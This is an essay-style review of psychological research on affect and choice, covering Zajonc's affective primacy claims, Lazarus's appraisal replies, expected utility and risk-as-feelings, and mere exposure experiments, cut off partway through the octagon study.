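# Affect as an input to decision-making: Zajonc's "preferences need no inferences" and the risk-as-feelings account

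## Feelings, preferences and the standard account of choice

In psychology, affect is the feeling that something is good or bad, such as mild pleasure at a familiar tune or mild unease at a stranger's face. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about when affect arises, and economists have mostly left it out of their theories of choice. On the standard account, a person first works out what a thing is, or what a decision may lead to, and any feeling follows from that. The social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980) that people can like or fear a thing before they know what it is. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that a person's fear of a risk can differ from their estimate of it, and that the fear then often determines what the person does. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues proposed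 in *The affect heuristic* (2007), a chapter first published in 2002, that people use a quick overall feeling of good or bad as a shortcut when they judge risks and benefits.

Someone in the United States who has to reach a city 1,000 miles away, and can either fly or drive, could decide by calculation. In May 2026 Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, estimated that American airlines had about one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles, while cars and light trucks had 6.9 deaths per billion miles, AviationPros reported. Over 1,000 miles, the chance of dying is therefore about one in 91 million by air and one in 145,000 by road, a ratio of more than 600. Boeing helps fund the centre that did the study but took no part in it, and federal figures also show that flying is safer. *Is flying safer than driving?*, from USAFacts, gives 2023 rates of 0.003 deaths per 100 million passenger miles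 by air and 0.53 by car or truck. That ratio is smaller, nearly 180, and the air figure includes small air taxis, which account for most deaths in American air travel since 2003. Once the fare, the fuel, a motel and two days of driving are also counted, flying is the better choice for most people.

The traveller may also choose with little apparent deliberation. He pictures the cabin door closing, feels his stomach tighten, and takes the car. National Geographic's *Can you overcome a fear of flying?* (2026) describes a 20-year-old London student who had not boarded a plane for seven years and watched his friends fly off on holiday each summer. Such a person may still judge the odds correctly. Loewenstein and colleagues observed that many people strongly fear plane crashes, which they themselves consider highly unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely.

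A defender of the standard account could reply that two hours of terror is a drawback, like the fare, and should be weighed with the others. This works if the traveller weighs the terror he expects against the long drive, but less well if the fear he feels while deciding settles the question before he has weighed anything.

### Affect, emotion, preference and inference

Slovic and colleagues define affect as a specific quality of "goodness" or "badness", meaning both a feeling state, conscious or not, and the positive or negative quality a thing has for a person. Their example is how quickly a reader senses the feelings attached to the word "treasure" or the word "hate". Affect is often very faint. Zajonc thought that nearly every perception contains some of it, so that people see a handsome house or a pretentious one and seldom just a house. He was willing to extend this idea even to the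 sight of the letter Q. He confined himself to the affect involved in approaching and avoiding things, leaving aside anger, surprise, guilt and shame.

An emotion is a fuller state than a mild liking, with bodily changes and a tendency to act. When a car starts to slide on ice, the driver's heart pounds and a foot goes to the brake, and that readiness to brake is part of the fear. The psychologist Nico Frijda, on whom Loewenstein and colleagues draw, considered a change in readiness to act the core of every emotion. Zajonc's claim rests largely on mild liking for shapes and melodies, while Loewenstein and colleagues write about worry, dread and panic. A finding about mild liking cannot be applied to dread without further argument.

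A preference is a liking for one thing over another. Zajonc contrasted such judgements with plain descriptions. "I prefer Camembert to Brie" is about the speaker as well as the cheeses, unlike "Camembert and Brie are soft-ripened cheeses". Economists use the word to mean a ranking of options, inferred from a person's choices, that need not involve any feeling.

To infer is to work out a judgement from features one has identified, consciously or not. Someone who notes a stranger's watch and car and concludes that he is rich has made an inference. Preferences can form this way too. A person who likes John because he is intelligent, rich and compassionate must, it seems, have noticed the three traits and combined them. Zajonc illustrated the opposite case with a rabbit that meets a snake. The rabbit has no time to consider the length of the fangs or the pattern of the markings, and it has to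 run before it has established that the movement nearby is a snake. But it has registered the movement, and much of the dispute between Zajonc and his critics is over whether registering something in this way is already a simple unconscious inference.

### Expected utility

The arithmetic of flying and driving is a rough instance of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. For each option a person lists the possible outcomes, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Each outcome has a probability p and a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it. The person multiplies each utility by its probability, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest total:

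EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a woman owns $90,000, of which $80,000 is her house, and the chance that fire destroys the house this year is 1 in 100. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss for $1,000. Her average loss from fire is only $800 a year, so on average she loses money by buying the policy. But an extra dollar usually matters less to people the more they have, and a simple way to express this is to let utility be the square root of wealth. Without the policy, her expected utility is 0.99 × √90,000 + 0.01 × √10,000, which is 297 + 1 = 298. With the policy, she has $89,000 whatever happens, and √89,000 is about 298.3. She should therefore buy the policy at $1,000, but not if the premium is above $1,196.

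Suppose her neighbour's house then burns down because of wiring that her own house does not have. She knows that her risk is still 1 in 100 and that her house is worth the same, so the calculation has not changed, yet she now pays $1,500 for the policy without complaint. What her behaviour shows about expected utility theory depends on which of several interpretations of the theory one adopts.

The theory can be read as a norm, an account of how a consistent person ought to choose. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. On this reading, the woman overpaid, and the $1,500 is not evidence against the theory. The Embry-Riddle study's lead author was also describing how people ought to choose when he told the university's news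 office that fear after an accident is natural but that decisions should rest on reliable data.

Expected utility can also be read as a description of which choices people make, with no claim about how they make them. On that reading, the $1,500 is evidence against it, unless theorists count her peace of mind as an outcome. Psychologists and economists have found many departures from the formula and built rival descriptions to fit them. The best known is prospect theory, which replaces each probability in the sum with a decision weight that may be larger or smaller.

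The standard account can also be read as describing a mental process, in which the woman estimates, multiplies and adds, perhaps without noticing. Loewenstein and colleagues note that many theorists of choice make no claims about process, and that those who do usually describe a kind of mental algebra. Evidence about feelings challenges this reading more than the others. If the woman had bought the $1,000 policy out of dread of fire, her choice would still have agreed with the norm and the description, and only the account of how she reached it would have been false. So an experiment can show that fear led someone to a choice without showing whether the choice was bad, or even unusual.

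### Where the standard accounts put feeling

Expected utility theory takes a person's utilities as given and leaves open where the liking behind them comes from. On the view Zajonc opposed, a liking or dislike forms only after a series of steps. The senses register a thing, and the mind encodes it in increasing detail until it has a representation of the thing's features. The mind then evaluates each feature, weights it by how much it contributes, and combines the results. Someone judging a man named John, for example, would decide how intelligent, rich and compassionate he is, perhaps give compassion twice the weight of wealth, and add up the values. This is formally very close to the expected utility sum, with features in place of outcomes and importance in place of probabilities.

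The view can be tested by experiment. If people like some polygons more than others because of how complex they are, they must take in the complexity before the liking arises, so they should judge complexity at least as quickly and consistently as they judge how much they like the polygons.

Zajonc believed that psychologists really did hold the view he was attacking, that thought must come before feeling. He looked through the indexes of the major works on cognition of his day and found no entry for affect, attitude, emotion, feeling or sentiment. A six-volume handbook of 2,133 pages had one entry for affect and one for attitude. He also admitted that his own 1955 dissertation assumed that values attach to the same features by which people recognise things. He accepted that thought can produce feeling, as when a listener enjoys a joke after understanding the punch line, but he objected to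 concluding that thought must come first because it often does.

Loewenstein and colleagues focused on a later stage, how evaluation leads to action. They opposed a view they called consequentialist, that people decide by assessing the consequences of their options (the term is unrelated to ethics here). On this view, the decision maker judges how good or bad the possible outcomes are and how likely, combines the two judgments, and acts on the result. Feelings may occur along the way, but they are epiphenomenal, by-products with no influence on what the person does. The nervous traveller's tight stomach would accompany the decision without affecting it.

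Theorists of choice had already found one place for emotion in this scheme. People can foresee regret or disappointment and count it among the outcomes, as the uninsured woman might when she imagines how she would reproach herself after a fire. Research on mood also fitted the scheme. The psychologist Alice Isen put people in a good mood, for example by giving them a small bag of candy, and found that they rated their chances of winning a lottery more highly than other people did but were much less willing to gamble. She explained this by supposing that happy people do not want a loss to spoil their good mood. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this reasoning is consequentialist, since the mood matters only as something the gambler stands to lose. The scheme had no place for an emotion that a person feels at the moment of choosing and that pushes the choice one way regardless of the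 person's own assessment.

Whether feelings come before thought is a separate question from whether they affect decisions. Feelings could come before thought, as Zajonc held, and have no effect on any decision that matters. They could also result from long and careful thought and then override it, as when someone reads a good deal about a disease and becomes too frightened to have the test. Loewenstein and colleagues rely on Zajonc for one of their premises, that feelings can arise without any thinking through of the risk, but most of their claims about how fear affects behaviour would hold even if he were wrong.

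### From Wundt to Slovic

The idea that feeling comes first predates the theories it opposes. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, argued in the 1890s that when something enters consciousness, we notice its affective elements before any part of the idea itself. In 1909 Nakashima tested this by timing people as they judged the pitch or hue of stimuli and as they judged which they preferred. The preference judgements were no faster. Zajonc later called the result inconclusive because Nakashima had not ensured that the two kinds of judgement were equally hard. For example, people can see a small difference in hue without preferring either colour.

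Zajonc revived Wundt's claim in a lecture to the American Psychological Association in September 1979 and published it as a paper the following February. Decision research went on much as before. Herbert Simon had turned the field towards the limits of human information processing in the 1950s, and from the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the mental shortcuts people use to judge probability, but these were also cognitive. Slovic and colleagues mention a 1995 survey of the field, "Decision Making from a Cognitive Perspective", that contained almost no references to affect.

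In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes who kept their intelligence, memory and logic but ran their lives badly. They could no longer connect feelings with the future results of their actions. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on such connections, which he called somatic markers. His conclusion that feeling is useful went beyond Zajonc's argument that it comes early.

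In 2001, Loewenstein and colleagues combined this work with clinical research on anxiety and emphasised cases in which feeling and judgement conflict. They cited the then-forthcoming chapter by Slovic and colleagues, which appeared in 2002. Slovic's group published another paper in 2004 with "risk as feelings" in its title. The phrase has since referred both to the proposal that fear can override a person's judgement of a risk and to the proposal that feeling is one of the ordinary ways people form that judgement.

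## What Zajonc claimed and what Lazarus denied

Zajonc made four claims about affect in "Preferences Need No Inferences". He held that it can arise before a person recognises a thing or picks out its features, and that people can like or fear something "perhaps even without knowing what it is". He also held that affect comes from a "separate, and partly independent" system in the organism, and that liking often settles a decision, with the person supplying reasons afterwards.

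A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Affect could come first without coming from a separate system. For example, a woman who answers the telephone might dislike the caller before she recognises the voice, even if the same system produces both responses. People could also find their reasons after deciding, even if their liking came from a close look at what they chose. A couple might inspect a house for two hours, grow fond of it because of the light in the kitchen, and tell their friends that they bought it for the schools.

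Zajonc hedged all four claims. He sketched three possible time courses for a reaction, and in each of them sensory input directly produces some affect. In two of the three, that affect is too weak to influence what comes next. One of those two follows the order in the standard account, where features come first, then recognition, then a feeling that results from it. So he claimed that affect can come first, but allowed that it often has little effect when it does. Near the end of the paper he admitted that his language had been stronger than his logic or his evidence could justify. In a later chapter replying to his critic Richard Lazarus, he called the subtitle deliberately provocative and said he had meant to suggest "an occasional independence of emotion from cognition".

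Zajonc limited his claim to liking and disliking. This matters because the limit excludes anger, guilt and shame, which are hard to imagine without thought. A man who feels guilty about missing his sister's wedding has to know that there was a wedding, that it was his sister's, and that he ought to have gone. Such cases are therefore no objection to Zajonc's claim. But he did not always keep to the limit. He closed by remarking that people do not marry, divorce, commit murder or die for freedom after a detailed analysis of pros and cons, and his experiments on mild liking have no bearing on such acts.

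### The arguments for affective primacy

Psychologists call the claims about time and identification together the affective primacy hypothesis. According to a later version in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness* (Murphy and Zajonc, 1993), a positive or negative reaction needs only minimal input and "virtually no cognitive processing". In Zajonc's best-known experiment, people preferred polygons that they had seen before but could not recognise. Otherwise, he relied on arguments about a rabbit, evolution, stubborn feelings and failed models.

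Zajonc's best-remembered argument is about a rabbit that runs from a snake before identifying it. He argued that affect must make the rabbit run, because it has no time to finish even a simple cognitive process. This does not follow. The rabbit might start running before it feels anything, just as people pull a hand off a hot pan before they feel pain. Zajonc gave no evidence about what the rabbit feels, or when.

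The premise is also weaker than it looks. Rabbits do not run from every swaying stem, so they somehow distinguish the movements worth running from, perhaps by size, speed or direction. Zajonc's own wording is consistent with this, since he wrote that the decision to run must rest on "minimal cognitive engagement", which is still some engagement. The example counts against a model in which the animal must complete a description of the snake before evaluating it, but not against one in which a crude, fast evaluation uses one or two features.

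Zajonc argued from evolution that feeling need not depend on prior thought. Animals had a limbic system, the deep brain structures that he believed control emotional reactions, before they had language or anything like the human neocortex. If human feeling always depends on prior thought, it must have lost its autonomy at some point. Zajonc considered this most unlikely, because evolution would not make a direct mechanism that worked depend entirely on a new one. He thought it more likely that affect had given up its sole control over behaviour "slowly and grudgingly".

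Breathing shows how an old mechanism can keep some autonomy and still come under the control of a newer one, which is roughly what "partly independent" means. It is far older than speech and continues by itself in sleep, yet speakers adjust it with every sentence. How much autonomy affect has kept is an empirical question. In *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology*, Scherer (1993) considered a similar proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and doubted that humans preserve primitive emotion systems which later functions affect only at the edges, because older and newer systems do not typically interact in that way.

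The evolutionary argument also relies on two meanings of cognition. Perception, memory and learning evolved long before language and the reasoning that depends on it, and rabbits are capable of all three. The early origin of affect therefore shows that affect does not need language, but it could still need perception and memory.

Evidence from infants raises the same difficulty. Zajonc pointed out that babies cry and smile long before they speak. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), the psychologist Richard Lazarus drew on experiments with the "visual cliff", a transparent table top over an apparent drop. Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett had found in 1984 that infants show fear of it only once they have begun to crawl. These infants cannot talk, but their fear seems to depend on something they have learned by moving about.

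Feelings can also persist after people learn that the information behind them was false. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, the experimenter gave participants made-up results showing that they had succeeded or failed at a task. The results continued to affect participants even after the experimenter admitted to making them up. Zajonc suggested that people use details to form an overall impression and then discard them, so correcting the details later doesn't change the impression.

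This is weak support for affective primacy. The participants first received information about their performance and then formed an impression, as in the standard account. What persisted was, in Zajonc's own description, an impression of their competence, which is closer to a belief than to a feeling. People also keep ordinary beliefs after losing the evidence for them; most people who know that whales are mammals could not say who told them. The participants may also have thought up their own explanations for doing well or badly, which they would still have after the experimenter admitted that the feedback was false.

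Zajonc had better evidence that people store impressions and facts separately. Anderson and Hubert had people form an impression of someone from a list of adjectives. The early adjectives influenced the impression most, but people recalled the late ones best. Posner and Snyder found that as a list of traits grew longer, people took more time to check whether it had included a particular word, but less time to check whether the word matched the list's emotional tone. Zajonc conceded that he could not tell from such data whether feeling and content separate when a person first registers something or only later, in storage. Only an early separation would support his claim that affect comes first.

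Zajonc's most direct attack on the standard account was that its predictions failed. If people arrive at a liking by weighting and adding the values of features, researchers who know the features and the weights should be able to predict it. Psychologists had tried for nearly a century, but according to Zajonc their models had rarely explained more than 20 per cent of the variance in people's judgements, a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual liking. In a 1973 study of soft drinks, people's judgements of similarity depended mainly on how cola-like the drinks were, while their preferences followed the drinks' popularity.

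Other explanations fit these failures too. Researchers may have measured the wrong features, assumed that everyone weights them alike, or added the values when the mind combines them differently. People also rate the same thing differently on different days, which limits any prediction. Zajonc himself listed some exceptions. Admissions officers' judgements of how similar college applicants were did predict their preferences, as did art-trained students' judgements of how similar paintings were. He explained this by saying that these judgements are already highly evaluative. The failures therefore count against models in which the features that carry value are the ones people use to identify things, but they do not show that people like things without using any features.

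### Preferenda

Zajonc proposed that people evaluate things using a separate class of features, which he called preferenda. He contrasted these with discriminanda, the features people use to tell one thing from another. Preferenda would be "quite gross, vague, and global". They might be too coarse for a man to judge whether he has met a woman before, but sufficient to attract him to her or put him off, and they would be available very soon after he saw her.

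Zajonc admitted that he could not be very specific about preferenda, his term for whatever preferences respond to. Brightness, hue and saturation explain almost all of people's judgments of how similar colours are, but a researcher could not discover those three dimensions from people's preferences among colours. Liking a colour therefore depends on something about it other than the properties by which people distinguish colours. Liking can also change while the object does not, as when people come to prefer a shape because they have seen it several times. Zajonc concluded that preferenda, if they exist, must be interactions between gross features of an object and the person's internal state.

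The idea is hard to test because an experimenter who does not know what preferenda are cannot vary them, hold them constant, or use them to predict which of two new shapes someone will like. It also brings back something like the view Zajonc was attacking, since a mind that registers a gross feature, combines it with its own state and arrives at "good" or "bad" has carried out a short computation. A defender of Zajonc can reply that this is not an inference, because the person has not identified any feature and drawn a conclusion from it. That reply supports the subtitle "Preferences need no inferences" only if "inference" is used in this narrower sense.

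Zajonc offered a reason why such a crude evaluation might be both quick and reliable. Sorting things into safe and dangerous requires only a yes or a no, and a system can get that from poor evidence if it has enough of it. He cited Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable relays by adding redundant ones. Suppose a rabbit has ten crude detectors that err independently, and each fires at 30 per cent of real snakes and 2 per cent of harmless movements. All ten will miss a snake about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). A rabbit that runs whenever at least one detector fires will therefore run from 97 per cent of snakes, but also from 18 per cent of harmless movements. If it waits for two detectors to fire, it will run from 85 per cent of snakes and fewer than 2 per cent of harmless movements.

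Zajonc thought recognition gains less from this arrangement because the clues that a face is familiar are seldom so redundant. Knowing that a photograph shows a man, for instance, gives viewers almost no help in judging whether they have seen it before. He called the analysis speculative. It explains how an evaluation could come before recognition but is not evidence that it does, and many psychologists would call what the detectors do cognition.

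### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

Zajonc had less evidence for his claim about decisions. He thought that "I decided in favor of X" often means no more than "I liked X", and that people buy the cars they like and then find reasons to satisfy their friends. He cited a 1956 study by Richard Quandt, who found that buyers often ignored the features they considered decisive and chose based on features they had earlier dismissed as irrelevant. He also quoted the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who described drawing up a balance sheet to decide whether to move to another university. Halfway through, she saw that it was not coming out right and felt she had to find some pluses for the other side.

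Quandt's buyers still chose on the basis of features, though not the ones they had said mattered. Ellsworth may have had good reasons that she left off her balance sheet. Zajonc's main argument was that for most decisions it is extremely hard to demonstrate any prior cognitive process. Yet in a footnote he cited Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that people have no access to the cognitions that determine their preferences and actions. If they are right, someone who cannot report weighing any pros and cons may still have weighed them. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that the reasons people give are a poor guide to how they chose.

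### Lazarus's reply and the charge of settling it by definition

Lazarus had studied stress for decades, and his central concept was appraisal, an evaluation of what a situation means for one's own wellbeing. In replies published in 1982 and 1984, he maintained that no emotion occurs without an appraisal, though the appraisal can be fast, automatic and unconscious. In *On the primacy of cognition* (1984), he also asked where emotion begins, and whether a sensory preference, such as a liking for sweet tastes, counts as an emotion.

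By 1991 Lazarus was defending what he called the strongest position possible, that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient for emotion. He thought knowledge was necessary but not sufficient. A woman may feel nothing when she reads that a company's share price has halved, then become alarmed when she remembers that her pension is invested in it and sees that she has something to lose.

Zajonc replied in 1984 that Lazarus had settled the matter by definition. If emotion must include appraisal, and if even the most primitive response to a stimulus can count as appraisal, then no experiment could ever produce an emotion without one. Lazarus could deny that a reaction too simple to involve an evaluation was an emotion, and he could suppose that any obvious emotion involved an appraisal too fast to detect.

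The objection is partly fair. Lazarus agreed that he treated appraisal as both a cause of emotion and a part of it, and he defended this by comparing appraisal to a microbe, which can cause a disease and be present throughout it without contradiction. But doctors can test for a microbe without first asking whether the patient feels ill, so they could in principle find patients who have the disease but not the microbe. Lazarus needed a similar way to detect an appraisal without inferring it from the emotion.

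Lazarus's treatment of drugs shows why his position is hard to test. Cocaine produces euphoria, apparently by flooding the gaps between nerve cells with chemicals such as dopamine. Lazarus suggested that the drug gives people a sense of energy and power, and that they feel euphoric because they appraise their situation in that light. This may be true, but he added that the effects of drugs do not undermine his position unless someone shows that they occur without any mediating cognition. It is hard to see how anyone could show this when the cognition may be unconscious. He also argued that one route to emotion is simpler than two, but his own theory has two processes, automatic appraisal and deliberate appraisal.

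Lazarus did have one experiment in which he could detect something like an appraisal independently. In 1951 he and McCleary gave people electric shocks along with certain nonsense syllables. Later they flashed these and other syllables too briefly for people to identify them reliably, and measured the skin's electrical response, which rises with sweating. Even when people named the wrong syllable, their skin responded more strongly to syllables that had come with shocks. Critics doubted that anything unconscious had happened, and a person who names the wrong syllable may have seen part of the right one. Lazarus took the result as evidence of unconscious appraisal. But a follower of Zajonc could describe it as an affective reaction without recognition, and the two descriptions don't lead to conflicting predictions.

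In the 1991 paper, Lazarus mentioned the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's fowl, which tell danger from safety by a built-in mechanism, and said that the most sensible choice was to limit appraisal to learned evaluations. On that definition, an animal that feared something on first encountering it, without any relevant learning, would be a counterexample to his claim that emotion requires appraisal. The visual cliff experiment supports him on fear of heights, but it leaves open whether all fears depend on learning.

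Zajonc's argument also depended on how he defined "cognitive". He wanted to reserve the word for processes that come after perception, which would make any evaluation during perception non-cognitive by definition. He had conceded in 1980 that the people who saw his polygons must have made some discrimination, "however primitive or minimal", below the level of awareness. Lazarus could have called this discrimination an appraisal if the resulting liking had counted as an emotion.

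### Arnold's intuitive appraisal

The psychologist Magda Arnold had described most of this process twenty years earlier. In *Emotion and Personality* (1960) she introduced appraisal as the cause of emotion and called it "direct, immediate, intuitive". Her example was a finger stabbing towards the eye. People flinch even when they know the other person does not intend to touch them, so they must have estimated the danger without reflection. Arnold thought a reflective appraisal usually follows and can correct the intuitive one, and so change the emotion.

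Arnold also wrote that people may like or dislike something before they can identify it. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, compared her book with Zajonc's paper point by point and found that they largely agreed about early liking. Both held that liking can precede recognition and that it concerns the relation between a thing and the self, which Zajonc illustrated with cheeses and Arnold with apples. But Arnold separated liking from emotion, which she regarded as a felt tendency to act. For example, a person who has just eaten may like a dish but have no urge to eat it.

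Zajonc cited neither Arnold nor Lazarus in 1980. Kappas thinks readers came away with the false idea that, according to appraisal theory, people must consciously think before they feel. He partly blames Lazarus, whose phrase "cognitive appraisal" shifted the emphasis towards conscious judgement. Lazarus later moved back towards Arnold, and wrote in 2001 that he had become "more impressed with the instantaneity of the process". Kappas is an appraisal theorist and goes rather far in claiming that Zajonc's findings support Arnold, but the passages he quotes do back him up on early liking.

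Leventhal and Scherer (1987) called the debate between Zajonc and Lazarus "a semantic controversy" in the subtitle of *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*. They tried to replace the question of whether emotion needs cognition with the question of what kind of processing is involved, and they distinguished three levels. At the sensory-motor level, a built-in mechanism responds to a stimulus. At the schematic level, a learned association produces the response automatically, as when a smell brings back a childhood fear. At the conceptual level, a person reasons. On their account, emotion and cognition start out as independent systems and become inseparably connected as a person develops.

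The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reached a similar compromise, which Scherer summarises. Lazarus may be right that the brain always transforms a stimulus in some way before an emotion arises, but this transformation need not be conscious thought. Zajonc is probably right that emotion does not require high-level thinking, but probably wrong if he meant that it requires no transformation at all.

However, the dispute is not only about definitions. Arnold believed that reflection often corrects a feeling, while Zajonc believed that feelings hardly yield to argument, and remarked that the best case for spinach will not reduce a child's dislike of it. Lazarus reported an experiment by Folkins, from his own laboratory, in which people waited between 30 seconds and several minutes for an electric shock. Stress was highest in the shortest wait and lower when people waited three or five minutes. In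 interviews, those who had waited longer said they had reassured themselves, for example by reasoning that an academic researcher would not dare to injure them. So people can calm some fears by thinking. A child's dislike of spinach may be different, since it does not rest on a mistake that an argument could correct.

### A sudden noise, a joke and a phobia

Suppose a door slams behind a man who is reading. He jumps, and for an instant something feels wrong, before he realises it was the wind. On a common view, found in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, the jump is not an emotion, because a reflex is a direct response to a stimulus while an emotion depends on how the person evaluates it. Lazarus could agree, and say that fear begins only if the man takes the noise as a threat. Zajonc set surprise aside, but he would still count the flash of unpleasantness as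 affect without identification. Arnold would say that the man appraised the quality and intensity of the sensation before he appraised its source. All three would classify the moment differently without disagreeing about what happened.

An experiment could still test whether the unpleasantness depends on what the noise means to him. A researcher could play the same bang to people expecting a balloon to burst at a party and to people alone in a dark house. If the first instant is equally unpleasant for both groups, it is misleading to call that instant an evaluation of their wellbeing. If it is worse in the dark house from the start, then the early reaction depends on much more than the loud sound.

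Jokes are the easiest case for the standard account, and Zajonc conceded this case. Nobody laughs at a pun in a language they don't understand, but understanding is not enough. A bald man may understand a joke about baldness and feel only embarrassment, which fits Lazarus's distinction between knowledge and appraisal. Someone hearing a joke for the third time still understands it but no longer laughs. Zajonc could say that the listener's state has changed although the joke has not, but he would have to explain why repetition spoils a joke when it makes people like a polygon more. He could also say that the audience may have liked the comedian before the first line.

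The phobia is the hardest of the three cases. A woman sees a spider behind glass, says sincerely that it cannot hurt her, and is terrified. She has identified the spider, so her fear does not support the claim that affect needs no identification. It fits better with the claim that affect and cognition are separate systems, since her judgement and her fear conflict and neither changes the other. Lazarus explained such cases by proposing that a person can make two contradictory appraisals at once, one conscious and one unconscious. On this account, the woman consciously knows that the spider is harmless but unconsciously appraises it as dangerous.

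If her fear is the only evidence for her unconscious appraisal, the appraisal merely redescribes the fear. The appraisal becomes an explanation if it has other effects. For example, she might overestimate how fast the spider is moving, or expect it to come towards her, and her fear might fall when those expectations change. If psychologists found no such effects, and her fear fell only through repeated contact with spiders while her expectations stayed the same, "appraisal" would be another word for fear.

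### Claims that experiments can decide

Scherer observed that evidence cannot strictly refute a definition, although it can show that a definition is of little use for research. Experiments therefore cannot settle whether every emotion involves cognition if "cognition" covers any response of the nervous system that distinguishes one thing from another. They also cannot test the claim that preferences need no inferences until someone says what counts as an inference.

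An experimenter can test the claim about identification by asking people which of two shapes they have seen before and which they like better, then checking whether their liking follows their past experience when their recognition does not. Testing the claim about time requires making the two judgements equally hard, which Nakashima failed to do in 1909. Even then, a faster liking judgement would not prove that the feeling came first, since people may need less evidence before they are willing to say which shape they like.

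Zajonc's claim about a separate system is harder to test, because two systems that are only "partly" independent could overlap almost completely. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which changes in thought should leave a feeling unchanged. Scherer, by contrast, predicted that nobody will find brain damage that affects emotion but leaves perception, memory, attention, reasoning and motivation intact, so a single clear case would count against him. To test whether feelings affect decisions, an experimenter can change how people feel about an option while keeping what they know about it the same, and see whether they choose differently.

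## Liking without recognition: the repeated-exposure experiments

People tend to like a thing more after encountering it several times, even without any reward. Zajonc described this mere exposure effect in a 1968 monograph, and most of his experimental case for affective primacy rests on it. By exposure he meant only "a condition making the stimulus accessible to the individual's perception" (quoted in Kirby, 2014, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*). For example, a commuter who walks past the same poster every morning may grow fond of it although she has never bought what it advertises.

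Psychologists used to explain the effect through recognition. In 1910 Edward Titchener wrote that recognising a thing gives a person a "glow of warmth, a sense of ownership, a feeling of intimacy". Later theorists did not appeal to this glow, but they also thought that people come to like a thing by first learning something about it. Albert Harrison thought that an unfamiliar thing sets off competing responses, which repetition resolves. Daniel Berlyne thought that liking depends on how arousing a thing is, which depends on how new or complex it seems.

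If that is right, the commuter should like the poster no better than a new one once she has completely forgotten it. If she still likes it better, seeing it before must be affecting her in some way other than through a feeling of recognition. Zajonc's claim that people can like things without identifying them predicts the second result, so he collected experiments in which liking rose even though recognition failed.

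### Words, ideographs and melodies

In 1971 Margaret Matlin showed people made-up words that looked Turkish, each three or six times. She then mixed in words she had not shown and asked people how much they liked each word and whether they had seen it before. People gave higher ratings to words they believed they had seen, as Titchener would expect. But among the words they called new, they gave an average of 4.20 to those Matlin had shown them and 3.90 to the rest. The gap was larger, 4.90 against 4.20, among the words they called old.

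A person who calls a word new may still find it slightly familiar, because familiarity varies by degree and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record the degree. Richard Moreland and Zajonc tried to address this problem in experiments in which they showed people Japanese ideographs 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27 times. People failed to recognise many of the ideographs, including some they had seen 27 times. Among the ideographs people judged unfamiliar, liking correlated with the actual number of exposures at 0.43 in one experiment and 0.50 in another.

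Birnbaum (1981) objected that a simpler theory explains such correlations. Suppose that exposure X raises one hidden quantity S, how familiar the thing seems, and that S alone determines both the recognition rating R and the liking L, each with some random error. Let a be the correlation between X and S, b that between S and R, and c that between S and L. If a researcher holds R constant statistically, the remaining correlation between exposure and liking is

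ac(1 − b²) / √[(1 − a²b²)(1 − b²c²)]

This is zero only if b is 1, meaning the recognition rating measures familiarity perfectly. If a, b and c are all 0.8, it is 0.39. Exposure can therefore seem to affect liking independently of recognition only because the rating measures familiarity poorly.

Moreland and Zajonc also ran an analysis that allows for such error, using a program that estimates hidden variables from several imperfect measures. They compared two causal models. In the first, exposure improves recognition and separately increases liking. In the second, exposure affects liking only by improving recognition. The first model fitted better, with a misfit score (chi-squared) of 39.0 against 83.6 for the second. Its path from exposure to recognition was 0.53, and its path from exposure to liking was 0.66.

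Zajonc emphasised the difference between the two scores, which is far larger than chance would produce. But his preferred model scored 39.0, while a correct model with the same degrees of freedom should score about 5, and seldom more than 11. His model was therefore also wrong, though less so. Such programs also normally assume straight-line relations. If liking levels off sooner than recognition as a thing becomes familiar, a theory with a single hidden quantity will fail the test even if it is true.

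William Raft Wilson, whose work Zajonc considered much firmer, controlled recognition by experiment. Participants heard a story in one ear and melodies made of random tones in the other, and checked the story against a printed text. Each melody played five times. Wilson then played the old melodies again without the story, mixed with new ones. Participants identified the old melodies correctly 59 per cent of the time in one experiment and 53 per cent in another, where guessing would give 50, but they still liked them better than the new ones. The table gives the average liking ratings that Zajonc reports for Matlin's words and Wilson's melodies.

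| | Met before, called old | Met before, called new | Never met, called old | Never met, called new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin's words | 4.90 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| Wilson's melodies, first experiment | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.75 | 3.07 |
| Wilson's melodies, second experiment | 3.51 | 3.85 | 3.03 | 3.02 |

Wilson's second experiment is particularly hard to reconcile with Titchener's account. People liked new melodies no better when they wrongly thought they had heard them before, and they liked old melodies less when they recognised them than when they did not. In the first experiment, though, the recognition rate of 59 per cent suggests that people remembered some of the tunes.

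### Octagons shown for a thousandth of a second

In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) set out to eliminate recognition. (Kunst-Wilson had previously gone by Wilson.) They randomly generated 20 irregular octagons and split them into two sets of ten. In preliminary studies, they made the viewing conditions worse until recognition fell to the level of guessing. The shapes were solid black on white, so this took one-millisecond exposures through filters that dimmed the light.

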